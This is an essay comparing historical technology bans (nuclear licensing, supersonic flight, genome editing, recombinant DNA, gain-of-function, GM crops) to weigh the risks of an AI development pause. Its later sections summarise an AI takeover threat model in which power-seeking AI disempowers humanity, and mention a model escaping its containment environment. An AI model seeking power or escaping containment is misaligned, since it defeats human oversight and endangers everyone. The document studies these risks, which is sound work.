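Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accept that the Three Mile Island accident led to expensive new requirements, but note that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations came before it, when the industry already faced new competitors and unpredictable demand. This is good evidence against blaming the accident alone, but weaker evidence against blaming regulation, because the Calvert Cliffs ruling had expanded environmental review of reactors eight years before the accident.

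They also object that the cost data leave out interest. If a builder spends evenly and borrows at 8 percent, interest adds about 22 percent to the cost of a five-year project and about 80 percent to that of a fourteen-year one. Slow construction was therefore even more damaging than the data show, whether regulators or builders caused it. South Korea is the only country where costs clearly fell in recent decades, but its figures came from its own nuclear utility, without an independent audit.

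Demand for electricity grew by about 7 percent a year in the 1960s, a rate that nearly doubles demand in a decade. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to roughly 2.5 percent a year, or 28 percent in a decade. A utility that had ordered a reactor in 1972 might no longer need it in 1982. Some owners slowed construction for that reason, which added to their interest costs and made the reactor look like an even worse investment.

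In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design didn't help, since the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four most common designs.

For one standard design, 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. According to a government database, these costs resulted from a combination of new safety rules, design changes during construction, repeated work and low morale. Workers were unproductive for three quarters of their scheduled hours, mostly because of problems such as missing tools and overcrowded work areas.

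Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in. They attribute roughly 30 percent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff interfering with work on site, another 30 percent to redesign, and most of the rest to worsening performance by construction crews. Regulation's full share is probably higher than the first 30 percent, because engineers redesigned the building partly to make it safer. These estimates also cover only one part of the plant.

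Nuclear plant costs were rising even before either halt. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report that they rose by 15 to 20 percent in the year to March 1968, with labour and materials accounting for about 6 percentage points. Interest, longer schedules and changing safety requirements also contributed. Regulation was probably a large cause of the industry's decline, but strict rules would have done less harm if demand had kept growing and coal had not been available as an alternative.

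In 1976, California barred new nuclear reactors until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. The government still has no permanent disposal site, and the ban was still in force nearly fifty years later. Wisconsin and Kentucky had similar laws but loosened them in 2016 and 2017 without waiting for the federal government. An unmet condition may therefore keep a ban in place for decades, though legislators can drop the condition.

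### Licensing reform since 2019

In 2019 and again in 2024, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to modernise its licensing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on reactor licence applications within 18 months and to overhaul its rules. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) gives the overhaul deadline as 23 November 2026. By May 2026 the agency had finished five of 27 planned rules, according to Power Magazine.

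The NRC charges companies by the hour for reviewing their applications. One of the proposed rules would cap the fees it can recover, as Trump's order requires. This would change the agency's incentives, because a slow review would cost both the agency and the applicant money.

The NRC has also written a licensing framework that suits any type of reactor. Officials expect it to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying, Nuclear Engineering International reports. A rule on contested hearings sets strict deadlines for cases announced from 3 December 2026. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls it the biggest procedural change since 2004. Another rule lets companies reuse data from military and Energy Department reactors. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that critics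 fear weaker independent oversight and that one commissioner worries about losing the agency's most experienced staff.

Faster licensing may not make reactors cheap. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia got their licences in 2012, but the second did not enter service until 2024. The owners of two reactors in South Carolina also had licences, but abandoned the project after its expected cost rose from $9.8 billion to $25 billion. Nordhaus argues that the main burden is the designs, which use ever more steel, concrete and backup equipment to prevent tiny doses of radiation. If he is right, licensing the same designs faster would leave most of the cost in place.

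The long gap in reactor construction has also made recovery harder. Crews at the Georgia and South Carolina sites laid concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the rate in industry guidelines, and Eash-Gates and colleagues list lost skills among the likely reasons.

Demand for nuclear power is now returning. When Trump signed his orders, an official told reporters that reactors on federal land could power AI data centres, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. The same article says a dozen American reactors had recently closed because they struggled to compete with cheap natural gas, so the industry's prospects still depend on the price of alternatives as well as on its regulator.

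### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) produced eight sonic booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that the share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91 to 73 percent. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land, with no end date.

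The FAA banned supersonic flight over land because it could not yet control sonic booms reliably or say how loud a boom people would tolerate. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency said even in 1973 that supersonic flight without a boom on the ground might one day be possible. It allowed supersonic test flights, but a company that solved the problem still couldn't carry passengers over land at those speeds. The ban therefore removed much of the reward for making a quiet aircraft.

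Few people had a strong reason to fight the ban. Ordinary jets could make the same journeys, and after 1971 the ban mainly affected Concorde, which belonged to British and French airlines. The FAA proposed noise limits for supersonic take-offs and landings in 1990, then withdrew the proposal in 1994 to do more research.

New aircraft companies revived the pressure to lift the US ban on supersonic flight over land. In January 2025 the start-up Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. Trump ordered the ban repealed that June. The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) gives his deadline as 3 December 2025, but the FAA did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026. Airlines will also need a separate rule on take-off and landing noise.

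The proposal would limit the boom's pressure on the ground to 0.11 pounds per square foot, about an eighteenth of what Concorde produced. But no one has tested how communities respond to the new aircraft. NASA built the X-59 to find out, and AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026) reports that NASA still has to measure the plane's sound before flying it over selected towns. The ban has lasted more than fifty years, and it may end before the research that was supposed to settle the question is finished.

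### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that about 75 countries prohibited using it to start a pregnancy, a few with exceptions, and that no country explicitly allowed it. Most of these laws have no end date.

Since December 2015, the US Congress has used the annual budget law to stop the FDA from considering applications to start pregnancies with embryos that carry heritable genetic modifications. The restriction expires unless legislators renew it, which they have done every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

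In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and other countries kept their bans. Almost nobody needed embryo editing, since most couples who carry a genetic disease can have a healthy child by screening embryos. Editing can also damage the wrong part of the genome, so the bans may have lasted because the reason for them still applies. In 2025 at least two American start-ups announced work towards edited babies, so the bans may now face their first serious commercial opposition.

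### Three halts that ended or loosened

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA joined from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria antibiotic resistance they had not had before. They set no end date, but called for an international meeting early the next year. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger.

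The halt on recombinant DNA research lasted only about seven months, and the scientists who imposed it were among those most eager to resume work. The National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

Virologists had more trouble agreeing about gain-of-function research. The kind that worried governments makes a virus more dangerous or more contagious in order to study it. In January 2012 leading flu researchers volunteered to stop some of this work for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for such experiments on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses until the government had a new policy. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced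 a special review for risky projects.

The review covered only a handful of projects, and the COVID-19 pandemic renewed the argument over laboratory safety. In May 2025 Trump ordered another pause in funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave his science office 120 days to write a new policy, but the deadline passed without one. The government has twice stopped the research before deciding on the conditions for allowing it.

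The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for several years after October 1998, although no law imposed the halt. In June 1999, five governments said they would block approvals until Europe had rules for labelling and tracing the products. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. The new rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the European Commission approved a modified sweetcorn for import.

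European farmers gained very little from this. The only genetically modified crop they grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998. A 2015 law lets each country ban crops that the EU has approved, and more than half of them soon did. In December 2025, negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the older rules. Foreign exporters had gained access to the European market more than twenty years earlier, but nobody abroad had much reason to campaign for European farmers.

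### Comparing the cases

| Restriction | End date or condition | Who lost most | Substitutes | Foreign competition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear licensing | None | Reactor builders, people living near coal plants | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Strong in reactors, weak in electricity | Reform since 2019 |
| US supersonic ban | None | Aircraft makers, hurried travellers | Ordinary jets | Concorde only | Repeal proposed after 53 years |
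| Heritable genome editing | Yearly in the US, usually none elsewhere | A few couples | Embryo screening | Very little | Still in force |
| Recombinant DNA | A meeting planned for early 1975 | Molecular biologists | Few | Scientists abroad largely joined in | Ended after 7 months |
| Gain-of-function funding | A new policy | A few virology laboratories | Safer experiments for some questions | Some laboratories abroad | Ended after 3 years, new pause in 2025 |
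| EU modified crops | New labelling rules | Seed companies, foreign exporters | Conventional crops | Strong | Imports resumed after 5 years, planting barely did |

The most consistent feature of the restrictions that lasted is that the restricted technology had good substitutes. When a utility cancelled a reactor, its customers still got electricity from sources such as coal, although coal smoke harmed people who had no say in the choice. Molecular biologists had no comparable alternative to recombinant DNA and returned to it as soon as they could.

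Setting an end date seems to help lift restrictions less than expected. The yearly vote on genome editing has become routine, while Berg's halt had no fixed end date but ended quickly because its organizers had a meeting to prepare for and wanted to resume their work. Foreign competition helped lift restrictions only where foreign producers could sell across the border. France's reactors did not put American utilities out of business, since France could not export electricity across the Atlantic.

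Six cases are too few to separate these causes, and famous cases are a biased sample. Suppose nine in ten restrictions last one year and the tenth lasts fifty. On any given day, about 85 percent of the restrictions in force would be the fifty-year kind, so anyone looking for examples would greatly overestimate how often restrictions last. Lasting restrictions can also be missed. If a rule stops a technology before anyone learns what it could do, no industry is left to object and historians have little to write about.

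None of these restrictions has lasted long enough to show that a freeze could be permanent. Fifty years is short on a longtermist timescale, but it is longer than the 40 years the average person alive today has left. The history of nuclear power should therefore worry people who want AI to cure their own diseases more than people who care mainly about the next million years.

### How far this applies to AI

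An AI ban in a single country would probably end much sooner than the supersonic ban. Far more people and companies want AI than wanted supersonic flight or modified maize, and falling behind would also harm a country more. Americans could ignore France's success with reactors, but a government that stopped AI while a rival continued would fear for its security.

The precedents are less reassuring about a worldwide ban. Of the six technologies, only heritable genome editing is restricted across most of the world, and those restrictions have not begun to loosen. The comparison is weak because demand for AI is much greater than demand for heritable genome editing, but it is the closest available. Today's models would also stay in use, and they might be good enough that few customers would campaign for better ones.

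The ban on supersonic flight limited speed, so it did not reward companies for building quieter aircraft, as a limit on the loudness of sonic booms would have. Similarly, a ban on AI above a certain capability gives companies less reason to invest in safety than a rule that lets them proceed once they have shown their systems to be safe. But nobody can measure the danger from an AI system as reliably as a microphone measures a boom.

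The supersonic and nuclear cases also show how a civilian restriction can last when the military still has access to the technology. The 1973 rule applied only to civil aircraft, so the air force could keep flying faster than sound. The US Navy kept building reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers throughout the decades when utilities ordered none. In both cases, the armed forces had little reason to press for civilian access. A national-security exemption from an AI ban could have the same effect.

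## Comparing the risks of going fast and going slow

A pause in AI development could drag on for decades, as California's ban on new reactors has, but it could also prevent an irreversible catastrophe.

An inequality can put both dangers on one scale. The one below is only an illustration, far simpler than the models of Bostrom or of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, and it considers nothing except humanity's long-run future. A pause of T years is better than no pause if

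(1 − f)(1 − h)^T(1 − p_T) + f·s > 1 − p₀

where:

- f is the chance that the pause turns into a permanent freeze
- h is the yearly background hazard, here the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI
- p₀ is the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe if nobody pauses
- p_T is the same chance after the pause
- s is the share of the future's value that humanity keeps if the freeze is permanent

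Without a pause, the chance of a good future is 1 − p₀. With a pause, a good future requires that the pause end, that humanity avoid other catastrophes in the meantime, and that AI then go well. The term f·s adds the value a permanently frozen world would still have.

Suppose a ten-year pause halves the AI risk from 20 to 10 percent, the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and a permanent freeze would destroy all the value of the future. If the pause were certain to end, the chance of a good future would be 89.1 percent, compared with 80 percent without a pause. The advantage disappears once the chance of a freeze reaches about 10 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk, and for a frozen world that keeps 60 percent of the future's value.

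| AI risk without and with the pause | Highest acceptable chance of a freeze, s = 0 | Highest acceptable chance of a freeze, s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 20% and 10% | 10% | 31% |
| 35% and 17.5% | 20% | 77% |

For example, s might be 0.6 for a stagnant civilisation that would probably start growing again one day. If s is larger than 1 − p₀, pausing is better even if the pause is certain to become permanent, because a stagnant world is then worth more than taking the risk of developing AI.

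The inequality is biased toward speed because it assumes that AI ends all other dangers if it goes well, but it also leaves out the people who die while waiting for AI. At the present death rate, a ten-year pause would have to cut the AI risk by almost 8 percentage points to save as many living people as might die because of the delay. The cut from 20 to 10 percent is large enough, but the cut from 3 to 1.5 percent is not.

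### MacAskill's numbers and Lifland's

The 3 and 35 percent in the table come from a disagreement between MacAskill and the forecaster Eli Lifland. In an endnote to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at around 3 percent and the chance of stagnation at 35 percent. Lifland replied in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022) with estimates of 35 percent for takeover and 5 percent for stagnation.

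For takeover, Lifland multiplied six probabilities, following a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

1. By 2100, developers can build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and is better than people at tasks that bring power (80 percent).
2. They have strong incentives to build and use it (85 percent).
3. Safe systems are much harder to build than systems that look attractive but seek power in ways nobody intended (75 percent).
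4. Some of the power-seeking systems do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage (90 percent).
5. They permanently disempower humanity (80 percent).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying Lifland's six estimates gives 35 percent. Carlsmith, who considered only the period up to 2070, first estimated 5 percent and later more than 10 percent. Small disagreements about each step can change the product a lot, and someone who gave every step 60 percent would end up below 5 percent. Lifland is pessimistic about the third step mainly because it seems very hard to control something much smarter than yourself. He compares it to a child who has to hire an adult to run a company. MacAskill thought that most of the century's danger came from hot or cold wars between great powers, whereas Lifland says that little of his 35 percent depends on such a war.

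Lifland and MacAskill disagree about stagnation largely because they disagree about when AI will arrive. Lifland gave transformative AI an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2100, and he infers from MacAskill's endnote that MacAskill gave it about a third. Lifland's figure leaves at most 20 percent for stagnation. He also expects that some countries would try cloning or genetic enhancement if growth faltered, and he thinks economic statistics miss much of what talented people produce in software. New fields can also make discoveries easy again, as deep learning did. Five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, also put the chance of stagnation at 5 percent, with individual estimates between 1 and 10 percent.

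Lifland also expects any stagnation to be shorter, averaging about 600 years, compared with MacAskill's estimate of more than 1,000. He doubts that one culture hostile to science could dominate the world for millennia, especially if stagnation had prevented the inventions needed to enforce it. If repeated catastrophes kept setting civilisation back, he would rather spend money on preventing them, or on refuges for survivors, than on sustaining technological progress. Overall, he thinks MacAskill overestimates the extinction risk from stagnation about tenfold.

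The inequality uses p₀, the risk if people build advanced AI, but the 3 and 35 percent estimates cover a century in which they might not. Dividing each man's estimate by the chance he gives to transformative AI puts p₀ at about 9 percent for MacAskill and 44 percent for Lifland. If a ten-year pause halves the risk and s is zero, MacAskill should accept up to about a 4 percent chance of a freeze, and Lifland up to about 27 percent. These limits still differ by a factor of seven, instead of forty.

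The chance of stagnation isn't the same as f either. Lifland's 5 percent is low mostly because he expects AI to arrive, which a permanent ban would prevent. In a century without transformative AI, the chance of stagnation would be 25 percent on his numbers and about 52 percent on MacAskill's. So even Lifland should take stagnation seriously as a consequence of a permanent ban. However, Lifland reads MacAskill's endnote as counting any slowdown in GDP growth, which is much more likely than growth close to zero.

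In 2022 MacAskill wrote that he didn't know whether speeding up AI would be good or bad, while Lifland thought it would be bad. MacAskill has since moved towards Lifland's view. In a 2025 interview he told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and that he recommended slowing the explosion of AI progress that might follow. He had once relied on long-run trends, which make dramatic change look unlikely. Over the years he had informally compared trend-based forecasts with those of people who reasoned in detail about causes, and he thought the causal forecasts had done better on COVID-19, solar power and AI. He acknowledged that the best general forecasters mostly disagree with him about AI.

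MacAskill still favors economic growth. He suggested that about 10 percent a year would be a good rate, which is roughly China's rate at its fastest and doubles an economy in about seven years. A later 80,000 Hours interview describes him as a researcher at Forethought, a non-profit that studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligence.

### Decades against years

Demographic stagnation does harm slowly. Suppose that research effort stopped growing tomorrow, with technology growing at 2 percent a year and β at 2. After ten years, technology would be about 3 percent below the level that steady growth would have reached, and after fifty years it would be about 36 percent below. But research effort is still growing, and the United Nations doesn't expect world population to peak until the 2080s.

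Most proposed pauses are much shorter. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two in total. A bolder plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes and recommends a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't stop superintelligence from coming but can slow it down until the world is ready. Even a delay until 2040 would end about forty years before the projected population peak. Only a ban that lasted for generations, as the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose might, would still be in force when a shrinking population began to matter.

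Delaying superintelligence also need not delay growth. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who introduce an interview about the plan, economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. These figures come from a scenario written by supporters of the plan, so they are weak evidence about what would happen. They do show that some advocates of delay picture a world changing faster than any in history.

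The same time scales weaken the case for a small speed-up. Since stagnation is so slow, the main long-run benefit of getting transformative AI a year sooner is one year less exposure to other dangers. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and an AI risk of 20 percent, that adds 0.08 percentage points to the chance of a good future. A year of safety work that lowered the AI risk by 0.1 percentage points would add slightly more.

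Accelerationists have a better argument for a small speed-up, which is that a cautious company that moves faster may build a lead that gives it time to work on safety later. But this works only if the company does slow down when it matters and its rivals don't speed up in response.

The other argument is that governments might permanently ban advanced AI before anyone builds it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett is reluctant to campaign for more AI regulation because he already expects too much of it, and a successful campaign would add to the excess. If each year of waiting carried a 0.5 percent chance of a permanent ban, building it a year sooner would be worth another 0.4 percentage points. But a visible rush might frighten governments into imposing such a ban. Barnett's forecast is also hard to reconcile with the light rules that AI companies have worked under so far.

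### Whether a delay buys safety

The assumption that a ten-year pause halves the risk is a guess. The risk would have to fall by about 7 percent of its value each year. If it fell by only 1 percent a year, the pause would lower it from 20 to 18 percent, and would be worthwhile only if the chance of a freeze were below about 1.4 percent. If the risk didn't fall at all, the pause would do harm even with no chance of a freeze, because of the background hazard.

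Estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) imply that the risk of an AI takeover depends heavily on the conditions under which AI is developed. Greenblatt puts the risk at 7 percent under Plan A, in which strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety. In less favourable plans, the US government secures one to three years for safety work, or a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. Under Plan E, which assumes the least political will, he puts the risk at 75 percent. If a ten-year pause did cut the risk from 75 to 7 percent, it would be worth having even with a 73 percent chance of a permanent freeze.

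Time explains only part of that difference. Governments that could agree to wait ten years would probably also spend more on safety, inspect laboratories and punish companies that neglect safety. If governments imposed the same delay without the money or the will for these measures, researchers might spend much of it waiting for permission to study the systems that matter. Greenblatt's numbers are also one researcher's judgement, and nobody can test them before the technology exists.

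Extra time might help even if safety research made little progress, because institutions need time to make decisions. MacAskill asked 80,000 Hours' listeners to imagine that all the technological change since 1925 had happened in ten years, while people thought and voted at their usual speed. In that scenario, the Manhattan Project would have begun three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that leaders with only 24 hours to decide would probably have acted more aggressively. This is a good argument against extremely rapid change after AI arrives. It is a weaker argument for halting development beforehand, since a pause followed by equally rapid change would only postpone the problem.

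A pause can also make AI more dangerous. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay tends to lower the total risk to humanity if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to raise it if AI risk is comparatively low. But it warns that AI itself could become riskier because of war or a hardware overhang, a stockpile of chips ready for use as soon as the pause ends. If an overhang raised the AI risk from 20 to 22 percent, the pause would not be justified even with no chance of a freeze. Human cognitive enhancement might instead make AI safer by making researchers smarter. A slow, supervised advance avoids most of the overhang and gives researchers stronger systems to study as they go.

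The best length for a pause depends on how much each extra year raises the chance that it becomes permanent. Suppose that the AI risk starts at 20 percent and halves every ten years, and that each year of the pause carries a 1 percent chance of making the pause permanent. The first year lowers the AI risk by about 1.3 percentage points and adds about 0.9 points of other risks, so it is worthwhile. By the fifth year the two are about equal. A five-year pause raises the chance of a good future by 1.2 points, and a ten-year pause raises it by only 0.6. Someone can therefore support a pause without wanting a long one, and the fear that it will become permanent may be a better reason to shorten it than to reject it.

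### Narrow AI as an alternative

Governments could restrict superintelligence and still let people develop narrow AI, which does only one kind of task. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, and the company has published predictions for more than 200 million of them. Biologists can use these predictions without worrying that AlphaFold will escape human control. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that people should build powerful tools but refuse to build systems that are at once highly intelligent, general and autonomous.

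Narrow AI would reduce the harm a pause does to people alive today. If narrow tools prevented a fifth of the deaths that superintelligence would, the cut in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay would fall from about 0.8 percentage points to about 0.6. A permanent freeze would also be less bad, because people would still have better medicine and energy, and perhaps better defences against pandemics.

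However, narrow tools might not be enough to prevent stagnation. If they took over half of all research work, the remaining researchers could at most double their output, far short of the nineteenfold increase needed to sustain growth through a century of shrinking population. Specialised tools may also leave gaps that only general workers could fill, as Barnett's MRI example suggests. Narrow AI can therefore make up for much of the loss from a ten-year pause, but little of the loss from a permanent one.

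It is also hard to say what counts as narrow. Google's AI Co-Scientist, which proposed drugs for leukaemia, runs on Gemini, a general-purpose model. Allowing such systems would permit most current AI, while forbidding them would stop some of the most promising research tools. A system with a narrow purpose can also be dangerous, since a program that designs proteins could help design a toxin. If such tools raised the background hazard from 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year, humanity's chance of surviving a century-long freeze would fall from 90.5 to 81.9 percent.

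### Which inputs matter most

The baseline for the next table is a ten-year pause that cuts the AI risk from 20 to 10 percent and has a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent. The background hazard is 0.1 percent and s is zero. Under these assumptions, the pause raises the chance of a good future by 4.6 percentage points. Each row changes only one input from this baseline.

| Input | Range | Gain from the pause, in percentage points |
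|---|---|---|
| Chance of a permanent freeze | 0 to 20% | +9.1 to −8.7 |
| Initial AI risk, which the pause halves | 3% to 35% | −4.4 to +12.6 |
| Share of the AI risk that the pause removes | None to nine tenths | −4.8 to +12.2 |
| Length of the pause | 1 to 50 years | +5.4 to +1.3 |
| Value kept in a permanent freeze | 0 to 0.6 | +4.6 to +7.6 |
| Background hazard | 0.008% to 0.2% a year | +5.4 to +3.8 |

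The top three inputs are nearly tied, and slightly different ranges would change their order. Any one of them can change a pause from beneficial to harmful.

A pause strict enough to work might also last, which is the best reason to fear a freeze. The best reply is that a single defector could end the pause. Unlike the other two leading inputs, the chance of a freeze depends partly on how the pause's legal terms are written.

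Carlsmith's list supports the optimists on the initial AI risk because a takeover requires every step to happen, and developers can correct weaker systems before they build stronger ones. Pessimists reply that correction works only while people can detect and reverse a failure, and one of OpenAI's models has already escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. That escape is evidence that companies make mistakes in containing AI, but much weaker evidence that an AI system could take over the world.

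How much a pause reduces risk depends on what people do during it. Researchers who can experiment on capable systems can reasonably hope to make them safer, and Anthropic reports fixing thousands of security flaws during its own delay. But giving a superintelligence the right goals is a different and harder problem than fixing software, and a pause that cut off access to the strongest models could prevent progress on it. Neither side has measured how a pause would affect risk, so nobody should be confident about whether it would raise or lower the total.

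The remaining inputs matter less within these ranges. The length of a pause has a small direct effect, but it also affects the first and third rows, because a longer pause gives safety research more time and a freeze more time to set in. The value of a frozen world is decisive only if a freeze is likely. Optimists can point to the chance that growth would one day restart, and pessimists to the dangers that would accumulate before then.

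The background hazard is central to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed, but over ten years it has the smallest effect of any input. With the other inputs at their starting values, the pause does more harm than good only if the hazard exceeds about 0.66 percent a year, more than six times Stern's figure. Someone who expects a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic soon can argue that the world needs AI's help too urgently to wait, but that argument requires a hazard above this threshold.
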